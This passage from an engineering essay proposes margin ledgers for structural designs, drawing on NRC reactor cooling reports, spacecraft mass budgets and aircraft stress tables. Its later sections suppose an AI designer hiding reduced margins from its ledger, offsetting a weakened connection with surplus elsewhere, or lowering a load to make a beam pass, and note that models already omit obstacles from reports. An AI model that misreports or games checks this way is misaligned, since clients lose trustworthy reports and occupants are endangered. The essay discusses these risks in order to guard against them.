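At Turkey Point, the changes to the calculated temperature had a net total of −28 °F but an absolute total of 80 °F, so some of them had raised it. Someone who saw only the net total would miss those increases. Both totals had built up in earlier years, and the only change in 2021, to some pipe data, had an estimated effect of 0 °F. The company still covered it in a 30-day report, presumably because the absolute total was already above 50 °F.

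Point Beach 1 started 225 °F below the limit, and corrections reduced that margin to 15 °F. The reactor's actual margin was larger, because the calculation is supposed to allow for its own uncertainty. But the record makes the loss obvious, and most building designs have no such record.

### Why the total ignores plus and minus signs

If the rule used net totals, an operator could make one correction that raised the temperature by 45 °F and another that lowered it by 45 °F, and would have no significant change to report. If the second correction later turned out to be wrong, the true result would be 45 °F hotter than the operator had stated.

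The rod's two changes, each worth about 8%, also cancelled out in the calculation. Adding their sizes regardless of direction would give about 16%, twice the rod's actual loss of strength, because this total measures how far the calculation has moved from the approved version.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, explains why the agency wanted these reports in 1988. A significant change may make the whole model doubtful, and even a minor one departs from what the agency reviewed and accepted.

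The absolute total counts a correction in the safe direction as much as one in the unsafe direction, so an operator close to the threshold has a reason to put off an honest improvement. It also doesn't show how much margin is left. *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment* (Messina, 2024) describes a database in which NRC staff track the margin at every American power reactor against stricter limits that the agency has considered. The staff use the net total for this, and reassess a plant's margin only if its calculated temperature has risen. A margin ledger should include both totals, because a reviewer needs the net total to judge the design and the absolute total to judge how much the calculation has changed.

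Records from many plants also let the NRC see whether changes tend to go in one direction, a pattern that would otherwise go unnoticed. In Messina's update and an earlier one, Clifford's *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment* (2021), plants reported 19 increases in temperature and one reduction, counting large and small pipe breaks separately. The imbalance probably has an innocent explanation, since one error in a supplier's model can affect several plants at once, and the count leaves out plants that replaced their whole analysis.

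### Has the rule changed?

The last amendment was in 2007, according to the eCFR text current to 17 July 2026.

The July proposal would keep the 50 °F absolute total and the 30-day deadline in the main rule. It would also create an optional alternative that gives operators 60 days and adds a second absolute total for oxidation of the cladding. Operators using the alternative could propose their own definition of a significant change for the largest pipe breaks. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine. When the agency finalised a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, it called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since a 2025 executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE,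 DOD*. The July proposal was therefore not yet final then.

Reanalysis doesn't always come soon after a quick report. The NRC has accepted reanalysis schedules that run up to four years ahead. It also says that some operators wrongly believed they needed no schedule if the temperature stayed below 2,200 °F.

### Spacecraft and aircraft records

Spacecraft engineers keep a budget for mass, because a launcher can lift only a limited load and spacecraft tend to get heavier as their designs become more detailed. A project starts with a reserve and releases it in stages. In early studies, the European Space Agency has typically added 5% to the estimated mass of existing equipment, 10% for equipment that needs small changes and 20% for new equipment, plus another 20% for the spacecraft as a whole. A new instrument estimated at 50 kg would enter the budget at 60 kg. If the finished instrument weighs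 54 kg, the project can release the other 6 kg.

A structural designer could release margin in the same way, keeping the 9 kN for sludge until someone has measured the sludge. But a spacecraft project can use nearly all its mass reserve by launch, whereas a structure needs some margin for its whole life. A conservatism budget therefore also needs a minimum margin that nobody may remove.

Aircraft stress reports usually contain a table of margins. For each part, the engineer lists the worst load case, how the part would fail and a *margin of safety*, which in aircraft engineering means capacity divided by factored demand, minus one. A part passes if its margin is zero or more. The 24 mm rod, with a utilisation ratio of 0.80, would have a margin of safety of 0.25. A reviewer can scan such a table for the weakest parts, but it would list 0.25 for the rod whether or not the designer had considered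 the sludge.

| Record | What it contains | What a margin ledger would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling reports | Every change to one calculated temperature | All the other margins |
| Spacecraft mass budget | Estimated mass and remaining reserve at each stage | Margins on strength and ageing |
| Aircraft stress report | The margin on each part in its worst load case | The designer's choices and their history |

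### A budget for risk

The NRC's proposal also contains something close to a conservatism budget. Operators who adopt the optional cooling rules could make plant changes that the main rule would not allow. They would have to add up how much these changes raise the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, and the total could be no more than about one in a million. An operator with an approved evaluation process could make a change that adds less than one in ten million without asking first. The NRC explains that if it judged each change separately, several acceptable increases could add up to a significant one.

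The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, describes looser limits in another part of the proposal. One change could raise a plant's yearly risk by at most five in ten million, and the total would have to stay below one in 10,000. A plant that started at half that total could make about 100 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching the cap. Under the optional cooling rules, by contrast, ten of the largest changes that need no prior approval would use up the whole allowance. A cap on total risk does little to stop gradual erosion if it is very large compared with each change.

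### Would a ledger work for AI-produced designs?

As of December 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to have required or proposed a margin ledger for AI-produced designs. One reason to require a ledger is practical. Volvo's engineers rarely recorded their margins, but an AI system can record every choice as it works, in a format that lets software compare hundreds of designs. Reviewers could then count how many choices widen margins and how many narrow them without first extracting those choices from the calculations.

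A ledger also commits the designer to its starting assumptions. Suppose an AI system has to enter all its starting values before it runs any strength checks. If a beam then fails a check and the system lowers the assumed load, the ledger will contain the old value, the new one and the order of events. The system would have to give a sound reason for the change other than getting the beam to pass.

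These benefits depend on the entries being true and complete. An AI system that hides a reduced margin in its calculations could also leave it out of its ledger, and some recent models already leave known obstacles out of their reports. The client should therefore use its own software to compare successive versions of the calculations and flag any value that has changed without an entry. An engineer can check the reasons given in a random sample of entries. If 5% of 1,000 entries are misleading, a sample of 50 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry is misleading, the chance is 5%, so the engineer should always check the entries for the most critical parts.

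An omitted assumption is harder to find, because a ledger with a missing line looks complete. The cooling reports have had this problem for decades. Cladding that stays hot for too long can oxidize enough to become brittle, even at the same peak temperature, but the current rule doesn't require operators to estimate how a change affects oxidation. Messina describes how NRC staff have had to estimate it themselves with a simplified calculation. The second total in the proposed alternative is meant to fill this gap. For a building, the client could supply the list of lines, starting from events such as storms and floods. A designer who hadn't checked diagonal winds would then have to write "not considered" on that line instead of leaving it out.

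A designer can also inflate the starting margin. If the budget covers a whole frame, an AI system could make the handrails far too strong and use the surplus to offset a weakened critical connection, and the frame's total margin would still look adequate. The NRC has a similar concern about operators who combine a change that raises risk with unrelated changes that lower it, because the total could hide a large increase. Its proposal would require operators to get approval for such combinations and to evaluate each change separately. A conservatism budget should likewise set a limit for each critical part and each scenario.

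The proposed alternative causes a similar problem because it makes an operator's new analysis the baseline for later changes. Suppose a client investigates a revision only if it removes more than 5% of a part's capacity compared with the previous version. Four revisions of 4% each would remove about 15% without an investigation. The ledger should therefore permanently keep the first approved design for comparison.

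### Who should set the budget, and what would it cost?

The designer shouldn't set the margin budget, because the budget is meant to limit what the designer can do. An owner knows the consequences of a failure, but may also want to save money on a building that other people will live in. The code authority could sensibly set the minimum, and the owner could decide how much more margin to keep, with advice from an engineer who has no part in the design. An independent redesign, or records of similar structures, would help that engineer choose realistic starting values.

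One fixed figure for every design would be too crude. When the NRC (1988) revised the cooling rule, one of its commissioners asked the public whether the rule should include "an explicit degree of conservatism". The current rule doesn't set one. Operators can either use a model with prescribed cautious features or use a realistic model and account for its uncertainty. In the realistic model, the allowance depends on how much they know. Similarly, the budget for an unfamiliar type of structure should be larger than for a familiar one.

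If an AI writes the record, most of the work would be in checking it. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on each of 50 sampled entries would need about 12 hours, compared with 400 hours for the full redesign in the last section's example. A human designer would also need time to write the entries, perhaps 80 hours for 1,000 of them at five minutes each. The nuclear industry has found even its narrower reporting duty burdensome. In 1987, and again more than 20 years later, some commenters asked the NRC to relax or drop the requirements. The NRC replied that without the reports it would have to revise its approvals and amend licences whenever someone corrected a model, which would be more work.

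The more serious objection is that a ledger could reward overdesign. A designer who has to justify every reduction, but not the starting margin, will find it easiest to start high and stay there. In the buildings that Dunant and colleagues studied, 36% of the steel was already unused, and a badly designed ledger could increase that. A ledger might also lead managers looking for savings to cut margins, since it would give them a list of every surplus. Volvo's designers kept quiet about their reserves partly so that they could use them later.

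The cooling records show how people can search for spare margin once they need it. When a plant falls short of the stricter limits in the NRC staff's database, the staff look for caution elsewhere in its analysis to credit, such as the lower power of older fuel. In the update for 2022–23, 20 of the 64 pressurised-water reactors needed such credits or new calculations to show enough margin in a large pipe break. This practice can be sound, but each credit uses up caution that might have covered another error. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warns that the drive for flexibility could introduce new weaknesses.

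To limit overdesign, the client should ask for a reason for each large margin as well as for each reduction, and set a date for reviewing every margin. The sludge allowance might be reviewed after the tank's first year in use. If no sludge has built up by then, the owner can use the 9 kN for something else, such as a slightly bigger tank.

It is too early to require a ledger for every AI-produced design, because nobody has published a trial showing that ledgers catch erosion. For a dam or a hospital, the client could reasonably require one now, supplying its own list of assumptions and using its own software to check for unrecorded changes. The client should require the same of human designers, which would avoid arguments about what counts as "AI-produced" and give reviewers honest human designs for comparison. For a cheap bracket, the aircraft engineer's one-line margin of safety is probably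 enough.
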